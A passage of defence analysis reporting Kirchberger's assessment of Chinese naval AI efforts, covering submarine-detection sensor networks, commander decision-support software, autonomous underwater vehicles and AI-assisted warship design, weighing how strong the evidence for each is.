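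The network may not work everywhere, because the shallow, noisy waters that Kirchberger says hide Chinese diesel submarines from the Americans would also make listening difficult for Chinese sensors. The deeper parts of the South China Sea are more promising, and the American nuclear submarines the network would listen for are larger than Chinese diesel boats. Kirchberger said that tracking everything in near real time might still be an aspiration.

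She says very little about AI for submarine commanders. Her table of organisations lists the Institute of Acoustics, also part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as working on "intelligent support" for them. Presumably such software would help a commander interpret sonar contacts and choose a response, but she does not say how it works or whether any submarine carries it.

The evidence on unmanned vehicles is better. She cites a 2019 count of 159 Chinese projects on autonomous underwater vehicles at more than 40 universities, up from 15 universities four years earlier. In 2018 a Chinese designer announced large robotic submarines for the 2020s that could lay mines or even carry out suicide attacks. Elsa Kania, an American specialist in Chinese military technology, thought at the time that this was more a signal than an imminent development. By early 2023 a Chinese torpedo maker was showing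 a picture of a large, heavily armed robotic submarine at an arms fair. The picture makes the announcement more credible, though it is much weaker evidence than a submarine in service would be.

AI may also speed up warship design, which Chinese researchers had called a bigger obstacle than shipyard capacity. Kirchberger repeats a report that their software designed a ship's electrical systems in one day, a job that normally took 300 working days. The software draws on decades of earlier Chinese designs and checks its work against them, so it should be most useful for parts that change little from ship to ship. It should be less useful for designing quieter submarines, because the older Chinese designs are too noisy.
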